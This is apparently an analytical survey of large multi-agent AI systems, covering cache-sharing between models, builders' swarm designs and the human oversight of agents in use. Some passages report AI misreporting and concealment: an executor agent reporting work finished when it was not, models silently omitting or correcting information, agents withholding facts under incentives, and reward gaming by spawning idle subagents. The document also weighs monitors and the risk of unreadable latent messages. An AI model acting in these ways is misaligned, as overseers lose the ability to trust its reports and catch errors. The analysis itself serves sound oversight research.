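The usual method relies on the key-value cache. As a model reads, each attention layer calculates two vectors for every token, a key and a value. The key helps determine how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value contains the information passed on to them. The model stores both in the cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. A second model that receives this cache can use the first model's processed version of a document without reading the document.

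A cache is enormous compared with text. Take a model with 32 layers whose keys and values have 1,024 numbers each. For every token, it stores

$$32 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 = 65{,}536$$

numbers, or about 131 kilobytes at two bytes each. Choosing a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, just over two bytes. A report of 1,000 tokens is therefore about 2 kilobytes as text and 131 megabytes as a cache.

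Most of this isn't extra information, though. If the sender and receiver are copies of one model, the receiver could calculate the same cache by reading the same text, so the exchange saves time but adds no information. It can add information if the sender has read material that the receiver hasn't, or if the sender is a different model that has understood the text better.

*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) connects different models by transforming one model's cache to suit the other model and fusing it with that model's own cache. Across a range of tasks and pairs of models, this gave better results and was more efficient than exchanging text. LatentMAS, which Jiaru Zou and colleagues introduced in 2025, passes caches between agents without extra training. Its agents can also reason in vectors that they never turn into words, so the caches can contain reasoning steps that never appear in text.

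Higher scores don't show which obstacle these methods removed. A direct connection should help if messages were leaving out information. It may not help an agent that has the decisive fact but fails to use it, which is the failure *Silo-Bench* reports.

Compatibility limits direct exchange in practice, because models differ in their number of layers, the length of their vectors, how they divide text into tokens and the directions they use for each concept. If every ordered pair of models needs its own converter, ten different models need $10 \times 9 = 90$ converters, and an update to one model could make 18 of them out of date. Models that exchange text need no converters. Direct exchange is therefore easier for one company with many copies of a model than for a mix of agents from competing developers, who may also not want to reveal their models' internal states.

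People also lose the ability to read the messages, because the logs would contain only numbers, and software like Xie and colleagues' message checker would have no statements to check. Tools like the J-lens might recover part of the content, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that it misses concepts without a single-token name and can't show how the concepts in its list relate to one another. A supervisor who saw "supplier", "bankrupt" and "delay" in the list wouldn't know which supplier was bankrupt or whether the agent believed it.

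Sharing a cache also weakens privacy. An agent writing a message can leave out the client's name, but a cache carries traces of everything the sender read, and removing one fact from it is much harder.

### Facts not sent, not used or deliberately withheld

A team's members may fail to use each other's knowledge because nobody sent a fact, because the receiver didn't use it, or because its holder withheld it on purpose. All three problems can produce the same wrong answer, but they need different remedies.

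Researchers can estimate the size of the first two from logs if they also test a single agent that has all the facts. In an invented example, this agent solves 80 of 100 tasks, while a team with divided facts solves 20. In the logs, every necessary fact came up in 50 of the team's discussions, including all 20 that led to correct answers. At the single agent's rate, those 50 discussions should have led to 40 correct answers, so the failure to use facts accounts for 20 of the team's failures. With all the facts, the other 50 discussions should also have led to 40 correct answers, so the failure to send facts accounts for another 40. The remaining 20 tasks were too hard even for an agent with all the facts. This method assumes that the tasks with complete discussions were no easier than the others.

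If agents share too little information, an orchestrator can start by asking each one for facts the others may lack, before any of them recommends anything. If they share enough but don't combine it, more messages could make things worse by burying the important ones, so it may be better to give the collected facts to a new agent that hasn't taken a side.

It is hard to tell from logs whether an agent deliberately withheld a fact or just failed to mention it. Disagreement isn't evidence of withholding either. *BASIS* (2026), which uses the HiddenBench tasks, notes that agents may disagree because they have different information or interpret it differently. It instructs agents to consider what the others might know or lack, and not to invent motives for them.

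Gurnee and colleagues describe two cases in which a model left something out of its reply. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic during a test and didn't mention them in its answer. While the model read them, the J-lens listed words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently identified the results as a trick. In the other, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected a tool's wrong output without telling the user, and the lens listed "secret" just after the wrong output appeared. These readings suggest the omissions weren't oversights, but a list of words is weak evidence of intent. Both cases also involve a model and a user, so they don't show how often agents withhold facts from each other.

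An experiment could test this by changing only the incentives. Every group would get the same facts and instructions, but in half the groups one agent would also earn a bonus if the group chose supplier A. If that agent mentioned its fact about B much less often than the agents without a bonus, forgetfulness couldn't explain the difference. Asking the agent again might not help, and the orchestrator would then need another source for the fact. In a network of agents with different owners, such incentives would often already exist.

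## How builders have organised large agent systems in use

Kim and colleagues tested systems of up to nine agents, but companies have run hundreds at once on jobs that last for days. Anthropic has described a search system and a team of agents that wrote a compiler. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, has used agents to build a web browser and a database. The Chinese company Moonshot AI sells access to an orchestrator that can direct up to 300 agents.

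| System | Agents | Who assigns work | What a working agent can read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Research feature | From one to more than ten | A lead agent | Its assignment and whatever it finds | About 15 times the tokens of a chat |
| Cursor's coding swarm | Several hundred at once | Planning agents | Its assignment, a copy of the code and, in the later version, shared notes | $1,339 to $10,565 to build a database |
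| Anthropic's compiler team | 16 | Nobody; each agent chooses | The whole project, including other agents' notes | Just under $20,000 |
| Moonshot's Agent Swarm | Up to 300 | A specially trained orchestrator | Its assignment and its own notes | More credits than an ordinary agent task |

Engineers often call these systems swarms. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models work as orchestrators, defines an agent swarm as a system with a single orchestrator. The orchestrator creates *subagents* as needed during the task, gives each a role, a model, tools and a context, and combines their results. This architecture is centralised, although the word "swarm" suggests that nobody is in charge. Of the four systems, only the compiler team had no centre.

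### Separate contexts for search

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how Claude's Research feature answers a question. A lead agent plans the search and creates subagents to carry it out. Each subagent searches in its own context and returns a summary of its findings. The lead agent then combines the results or creates more subagents. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources. The lead agent also saves its plan outside its context, because the system cuts off any context that grows past 200,000 tokens.

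The subagents depend heavily on what the lead agent writes in their assignments. Early versions of the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then studied the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers now instruct the lead agent to give every subagent an objective, an answer format, guidance on sources, and clear limits. They also had to tell it how many subagents to create, because it had sometimes created 50 for a simple question. It now uses one agent to find a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

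Information can be lost when subagents condense their findings for the lead agent. For long results such as code or reports, Anthropic recommends that subagents save the full version in a file and send the lead agent only a reference to it. This gives the lead agent access to the full results without filling its context.

On the company's own research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as its lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 index. The team divided up the work and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. If scores on this test run from 0 to 100, the single agent can't have averaged more than about 53, because a 90.2 per cent improvement on any higher score would exceed 100. That left plenty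 of room for a team to help, as on the financial questions Kim and colleagues used.

The team also used many more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Some of the 90.2 per cent gain may therefore come from the extra tokens. It would be fairer to compare the team with a single agent allowed the same number of tokens, although that agent might run out of context before using them all. Separate contexts are one way round that limit.

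The lead agent waits for every subagent in a batch to finish before it continues. It can't redirect a subagent that has gone wrong, and one slow search can hold up the whole system. Even so, running searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent.

### One history or many

The day before Anthropic published its account, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers against building multi-agent systems. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines a request for a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent builds the background and another the bird. If the background looks like Super Mario Bros., the agent that combines the parts has to work with pieces that don't match. Giving both subagents the original request would help, but they could still choose different visual styles because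 neither can see the other's work.

Yan concludes that agents should share their full histories, not just messages. Every action contains unstated decisions, and these can conflict when several agents act separately. Yan would therefore use a single agent with one continuous history by default.

Sharing everything with every agent quickly becomes impractical in a large team. If ten agents each produce 50,000 tokens and read all of each other's output, each has 500,000 tokens in its context, well over the limit in Anthropic's system. For very long jobs, Yan suggests using another model to compress the history into its key events and decisions, but warns that this is hard to get right.

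The two companies disagreed less than their advice suggests, because Anthropic's subagents mostly read while the ones in Yan's example write. If two search agents make different assumptions, the lead agent can compare their lists, but if two coding agents do so, their parts don't fit together. Anthropic also wrote at the time that most coding offered less work for agents to do in parallel than research did.

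Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some multi-agent systems had begun to work at Cognition. Usually one agent writes the code and others advise it. In one arrangement, a second agent reviews each pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) and finds an average of two bugs, about 58 per cent of which are severe.

The reviewer works best if it has not seen the coding agent's history, contrary to the original advice to share everything. Yan thinks a short context helps because models make worse decisions as their contexts grow. A reviewer that starts from the code may also question an instruction that the coding agent accepted, such as a user's request for something insecure. The coding agent then uses its fuller knowledge of the job to decide which of the reviewer's findings matter. These results are some evidence that two copies of a model don't always miss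 the same bugs, but Yan doesn't report how many bugs both agents missed.

Cognition also had a cheap, fast model, SWE-1.5, do the work and call a stronger one when it got stuck. SWE-1.5 was poor at detecting when it needed help, an ability that economic models of hierarchy assume workers have. It was also poor at formulating questions. Its successor did better, though not as well as Yan wanted. The arrangement worked well when both models were among the most capable available and each could pass on the jobs that the other did better.

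In the newest version of Devin, a manager agent can split a large job among "child" agents. Managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they hadn't examined, and to write as if the child agents had the same context. The child agents didn't pass on discoveries that affected each other's work until Cognition's engineers made changes to encourage it. Yan still considers networks of agents that negotiate freely with each other "mostly a distraction".

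### From equal agents to planners

Cursor began with agents of equal rank. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how they shared one file that showed what each agent was doing. To claim a task, an agent had to lock the file, change it and unlock it, so that no two agents would take the same task. Some agents held the lock for too long or never released it, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

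Only one agent can hold a lock at a time. If each agent needs it for a share $s$ of its working cycle, a team of any size can do the work of at most

$$\frac{1}{s}$$

agents. If waiting was the only thing that slowed Cursor's team down, each agent must have held the lock for between a third and a half of its cycle.

Cursor then removed the lock and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe edits and avoided hard problems. A small edit is less likely to conflict with another agent's work.

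Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the designs that followed. In one, a planner set out the work, an "executor" assigned it to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the slowest worker held up each round. Cursor then gave the planning to the executor and let it run continuously. The executor sometimes stopped assigning work, did the coding itself, or reported that it had finished when it hadn't. By then it had at least nine duties, from research to merging other agents' code, which Lin thinks was too many.

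In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project. It can hand parts of it to subplanners, which can create more subplanners. Planners don't write code. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner that set the task a report on what it did, including its concerns and any departures from the plan. Planners are therefore fairly well informed about the work below them, while workers know little about the wider project. Lin reports that this design let the system grow to several hundred agents at once.

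Cursor's central "integrator" agent, which controlled quality and merged everyone's work, made things worse because hundreds of worker agents had to wait for it, so Lin's team removed it. They also stopped requiring every commit, or saved change to the code, to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single mistyped name could stop the whole project while many agents got in each other's way trying to fix it. Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady without the rule, and suggests a final clean-up before release.

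The swarm worked on the browser for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code, peaking at around 1,000 commits an hour. These figures measure activity more than quality. Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use, and Fortune (2026) reported that such swarms weren't ready for business use. According to Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*, paying customers can now try a long-running agent that came out of the research.

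#### Two swarms on the same task

Cursor later tested a redesigned swarm against the one that had built the browser, as Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Both had to build a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor ran each swarm with four combinations of models. After four hours, the new swarm passed between 73 and 85 per cent of a hidden set of tests, and the old one between 11 and 77 per cent. All four of the new swarm's runs later reached 100 per cent.

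The old swarm also had planners, so a hierarchy alone wasn't enough to keep its agents from colliding. When it used the model Grok 4.5, planners that didn't know about each other built the same parts in different ways, and the project ended up with three separate SQL packages. One file collected 7,771 conflicting changes, while the most for any file in the new run was 47. Cursor's team paused the old run before the end of its second hour, when it had made 68,000 commits at roughly 70 times the new swarm's pace. Lin's headline figure for the new system, a peak of 1,000 commits per second, is therefore a poor guide to how much useful work the system does.

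In the new swarm, planners must make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the project decide the same question. Agents record important decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision links to the document that records it. Each agent starts by reading a short "Field Guide" that other agents have written about surprises they met. Agents therefore get some of the shared knowledge that Yan wanted without reading each other's full histories, much as programs in Hearsay-II shared knowledge through its blackboard.

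Lin's team also had a neutral agent handle conflicting changes, because workers tended to overwrite each other's work or abandon their own. Some reviewers saw a worker's full history, others only its output or only the code, and some ran on different models. No type of reviewer caught everything, but together they caught more. Lin suspects this review contributed a lot to the quality of the result, but the test compared the two swarms as a whole, so it can't show how much any one change helped.

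The cheapest of the four runs cost $1,339, with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 as worker. The most expensive cost $10,565, with GPT-5.5 in both roles. Nearly all of the difference came from the workers, which cost $411 in the cheapest run and $9,373 in the most expensive. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* attributes this difference almost entirely to price. But it also reports that the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens, over five times the 2.6 billion used in the cheapest run.

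The planner can also affect what the workers cost. Planning cost slightly less with Claude Fable 5 than with Opus 4.8, but the Composer workers used several times as many tokens, and the total rose to $2,234.

### A compiler team without an orchestrator

Around the time Cursor was giving up on equal agents, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used them successfully. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that translates code in the C language into instructions for a processor. The agents had no orchestrator and exchanged no direct messages. Each agent worked on its own copy of the project and sent its changes to a shared repository, where the others could fetch them.

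An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file with the task's name to the repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. Agents also left notes about their progress and failed attempts. Each new session started with an empty context, so the agent relied on these notes to learn what had already happened.

The team produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor, and it passes 99 per cent of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. But it relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The programs it produces with all its optimisations on run less efficiently than those GCC produces with none. Towards the end of the project, new features and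 repairs often broke things that had worked.

Claiming tasks probably worked better here than at Cursor because each task had its own lock, so a slow agent didn't stop the others from claiming something else. The compiler tests also supplied hundreds of separate problems, and an agent could pick any test that was still failing. The agents also ran on a newer model, so it is hard to tell how much the arrangement itself helped.

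The arrangement failed when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which has to compile as a whole. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the bug had to involve those randomly selected files, so different agents could work on different bugs.

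Suppose that 10 of 1,000 files trigger a bug, and each agent tries the new compiler on 50 files chosen at random. An agent then meets at least one of the bugs with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

and two agents will seldom meet only the same one. Carlini had in effect divided up the work as a planner would, but by changing the test instead of giving orders.

The compiler's code is public, so outsiders could judge it. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed it and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). A larger project followed, on software that people already used. The Decoder reports that 64 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another language. They wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000.

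### An orchestrator trained to divide work

Anthropic and Cursor shaped how their orchestrators divide work, mainly by rewriting the orchestrators' instructions. Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report on one of its models, explains the method.

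Only the orchestrator learns, while the subagents are fixed copies of an earlier version of the model. If they all learned together, it would be hard to know which of them deserved credit, because a team can reach the right answer even if one subagent did badly, or the wrong answer even if most did well. With fixed subagents, the orchestrator can treat their reports like the results of any other tool and learn when to use them.

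For a task $x$ and a final answer $y$, the orchestrator's reward is

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x, y)$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures the quality of the answer. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating subagents, because an orchestrator might otherwise learn to do everything alone before it has tested whether dividing the work is better. It could then increase its reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fall to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the answer.

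Moonshot limits how long the work may take by counting "critical steps". In each stage $t$, the orchestrator takes some steps itself and may start several subagents in parallel. The stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent, so

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t} \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right)$$

where $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the orchestrator's number of steps and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is that of subagent $i$. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 10 and 40. The stage counts as 41 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same work evenly, each subagent takes 20 steps and the stage counts as 21. The total work is 61 steps in both cases, so the measure rewards speed and not economy. Moonshot tells customers that swarm tasks use significantly more credits than ordinary agent tasks.

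In searches that had to collect many items, the swarm achieved an F1 score of 79.0 per cent, compared with 72.8 per cent for a single agent. F1 combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system finds. The swarm was also up to 4.5 times as fast.

With Kimi K2.5, the swarm could use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* gives limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the later Kimi K2.6, and states that the system now runs on Kimi K3. That model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. In one example, 300 subagents searched for the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 subjects. In another, a team of subagents wrote a 100-page review of 40 papers, with each responsible for a chapter.

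Each subagent keeps detailed notes but sends only its key conclusions to the orchestrator. This works well for a list of YouTube channels, where the parts hardly depend on each other. It could work less well for the review, because subagents working on different chapters might interpret the same paper differently, and the orchestrator might never see the passages that would reveal the discrepancy.

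Moonshot AI advertises the swarm as about 4.5 times faster than a single agent, but the technical report gives that figure as the maximum. On BrowseComp, the swarm raised accuracy from 15.9 to 33.3 per cent and cut critical steps by about 40 per cent, which makes it roughly 1.7 times faster. Moonshot doesn't name the model behind these BrowseComp figures, so readers can't judge from them how well the current system performs.

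Moonshot has also published its training method for Kimi K2.5. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this the most openly documented case of a company training an orchestrator, but concludes that Moonshot has released too little for others to reproduce the full training.

### Evidence from the builders

Nearly all of these results come from the companies that sell the systems or the models inside them. Anthropic used its own test to score its research system. Cursor sells Composer 2.5, the worker model in its cheapest run, so it benefits if customers believe cheap workers are good enough. Outsiders can inspect the compiler and one of the SQLite versions, but they can't rerun Anthropic's research test.

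The comparisons also leave it unclear how much the architecture matters. Anthropic compared a team of agents to a single agent that used far fewer tokens, and Moonshot's count of critical steps leaves out most of the work a swarm does in parallel. Cursor's SQLite test was better controlled, with the same task, models and time limit for both swarms. But it didn't include a single agent, and Lin doesn't report repeated runs.

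Most of the work was searching or programming, often with a clear test of success. Yan points out that a browser or a compiler either works or doesn't, whereas most real software also depends on people's taste and judgement. Carlini's agents could choose their own tasks because they could see from a test what was still broken. A team planning a company's strategy would have no such test, and equal agents might find it much harder to agree on what to do next.

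Builders also tend to publish what worked. Cursor describes its failures openly, but as steps towards a design that succeeded. Lin wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol in the SQLite test, but the swarm ran out of control with it and there was no time to adjust the instructions, so the team used GPT-5.5 instead. The new swarm therefore succeeded with every combination in a test that left out a model it couldn't yet manage. A company that tries a swarm and goes back to a single agent has less reason to write about it, so we can't tell from these accounts how often a large team is worth its cost.

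## What people do in AI systems now in use

Large agent systems do most of their work with nobody watching, but people still start them, answer their questions and take responsibility for the results. Some companies have begun to publish records of this human work. Most of these records concern programming, where people can test what the agents produce. The records therefore probably show human control under fairly favourable conditions.

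### Approving and interrupting

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for permission before every action unless the user changes the settings, so new users start out as approvers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks what people do as they get used to the agent. Anthropic used Claude to classify about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. It also classified 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on its models.

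People who have used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, they do so over 40 per cent of the time. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

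That is plausible, but the same figures could also mean less oversight. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. Suppose a new user gets ten requests per turn, refuses one request in 50, and also interrupts 5 per cent of turns. The share of turns in which she corrects the agent is

$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.98^{10} = 0.22$$

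If she later switches to automatic approval and interrupts 9 per cent of turns, she corrects the agent less than half as often as before. But if she had previously refused only one request in 1,000, her earlier correction rate would have been 6 per cent, and her corrections would have increased. So we need to know how often new users refuse requests before we can tell whether experienced users exercise more control or less.

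People who find the agent's mistakes annoying may also give up long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group of experienced users even if nobody's habits changed.

Monitoring is easy when the work is short. The median turn takes about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Code is used for an average of 20 hours a week, and few people could watch closely for that long. Monitoring also comes too late for an action that can't be undone. Only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls appeared irreversible, but there are so many calls that these could still include some serious mistakes.

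Among the customers' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes inferred human involvement where there was none. Approving every step is less practical when a task has hundreds of steps, so people are less involved in the tasks where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

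The agent can also stop by itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. In 35 per cent of the stops that Anthropic sampled, it offered the user a choice between approaches, which makes the user a consultant. In another 23 per cent it asked for credentials or approval, which makes the user an approver. One person can hold both roles within an hour. These questions are useful only if the agent can detect when it needs help, and Cognition's SWE-1.5 was weak at this.

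Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Interventions may have fallen because the agent made fewer mistakes or because people stopped looking for them, although in the second case the success rate would be less likely to improve. Claude also judged whether tasks succeeded, so neither figure would reflect errors that both it and the staff missed.

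### Directing research

A person who directs research gives an agent a goal and some idea of a good result, and the agent works out the steps. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development works this way. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

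Of the work that Anthropic measured, Claude led less than 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, so people still usually directed the AI closely. None was at AL5, where the AI would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and test and release the solution.

Anthropic's own models rated the tasks, using Slack messages and other internal records. A constant bias in Claude's favour is unlikely to explain the rise, because it would also have pushed February's figure well above 1 per cent. A growing bias could explain part of it. For example, if agents now write more of the records, a model may take an agent's positive report on a finished task as evidence that the agent led it. People could check this by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's ratings. With 400 tasks, they could estimate the share that Claude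 leads to within about four percentage points. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

These ratings still seem better than asking staff for their impressions. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions, and cited its own research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

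Supervision is harder to define when thousands of agents work at once. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before it happens, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today reports that this second system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. It therefore shows a person at most about one transcript in a million.

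The engineers who set the tasks also see results, so people see more than those 50 cases. A low rate isn't necessarily bad, because the agents may be behaving well and most of the transcripts may be ordinary. But the rate would also be low if the monitor missed bad actions. Anthropic could test for this by planting bad actions of known kinds and counting how many the monitor catches.

#### How often the agents need help

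OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the preceding six months, its researchers intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged the results, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Some of the successful tasks would have failed without intervention, so a success rate that includes them overstates what the agents could do alone.

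By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June the ratio had been less than one. To work out how many agents a person can support, which Garicano's theory and the models of Ide and Talamàs call the span of control, we also need to know how long each intervention takes. Suppose an agent spends two hours on a task, half of the tasks need help once, and each intervention takes 20 minutes. A person then spends an average of 10 minutes per task and can support 12 agents. If each intervention takes an hour, the person can support only four. OpenAI's figure gives a rough value for how often help is needed, but not for how long it takes. A full calculation would also include the time people spend setting tasks and checking the results.

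OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It classified its agents' output by type of research work, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text. This is weak evidence about who makes the plans, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. An agent can also influence a decision without making it, by choosing which experimental results to include in its summary.

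The researchers also ask each other for help less often. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help have declined, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. The agents are apparently good at solving these technical problems, so the researchers save time. But the people who used to answer the questions also learned from them what was going wrong across the company, and they now hear less about it.

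### Reviewing more than anyone can read

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output by the number of pull requests merged into its code per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

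The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. Not all of this increase was due to AI, and developers were not randomly assigned to use it. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The pull requests also got longer, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

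The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people who reviewed them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The table converts these percentages into approximate numbers, starting from 100 pull requests before the target.

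| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the share of pull requests that received their comments fell by almost half. The number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to examine a fairly fixed number of changes closely and to have given the rest of their extra work quick approvals. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but reviewers who were twice as busy probably read less carefully than before.

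He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain over several years. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so its doubled output is probably close to the best that a company could expect. Other companies may share its problem with reviewing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has also become the constraint at Anthropic, which describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, the rule behind Branwen's argument about human supervisors.

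#### One engineer and the Bun port

The rewrite of Bun, the JavaScript tool mentioned earlier, took this much further. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, directed the work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes supervising about 50 workflows, each a prepared series of steps for agents to follow. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains how the main stage worked. Sumner divided the agents into four groups of 16, gave each group its own copy of the code, and banned slow commands. The agents translated 535,496 lines in two days. Each change went through two reviews for faults before the agents saved it. None of the finished translation compiled at first, and the agents spent roughly another 12 hours fixing about 1,600 errors.

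One person reading 1,000 lines an hour would need about 67 eight-hour days to read the original code alone. Sumner couldn't have reviewed the new version in the ordinary sense while the agents were writing it. Instead, he controlled the process by changing how the agents divided the work, what they were allowed to run, and what had to happen before a change went in.

The result seems to work. Sumner writes that Claude Code has used the new version since 17 June 2026, that it starts 10 per cent faster on Linux, and that "barely anyone noticed" otherwise. Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was higher than any in the public releases, which supports the claim that Claude Code uses the new version. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the rewrite appearing successful. The task suited this kind of supervision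 because the old program showed what the new one was supposed to do. An engineer designing a new product would have had to look at much more of the work to know whether it was right.

### Whether the pair beats the better partner

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone. They tended to fall short of the better partner on tasks that required a decision, such as detecting fake reviews, and did better on tasks that involved creating something. Combinations outperformed both partners when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

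It is easy to see how a person can make a good system worse. Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time and a person 70 per cent, and she replaces its answer with her own in a fifth of cases chosen at random. The pair is right in

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.86$$

of cases, which is worse than the AI alone. She improves the result only if she overrules the AI in cases where her own answer is more likely to be right than its answer. So she needs to know when the AI is unreliable, and that is a different skill from doing the task.

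The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most tested simpler systems than today's agents. In a typical experiment, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer, which is quite different from supervising an agent for an afternoon. The comparison with the better partner alone also isn't enough to decide whether to keep a person in the system, because a bank, for example, might accept slightly worse average loan decisions in exchange for a human who catches the occasional disastrous one.

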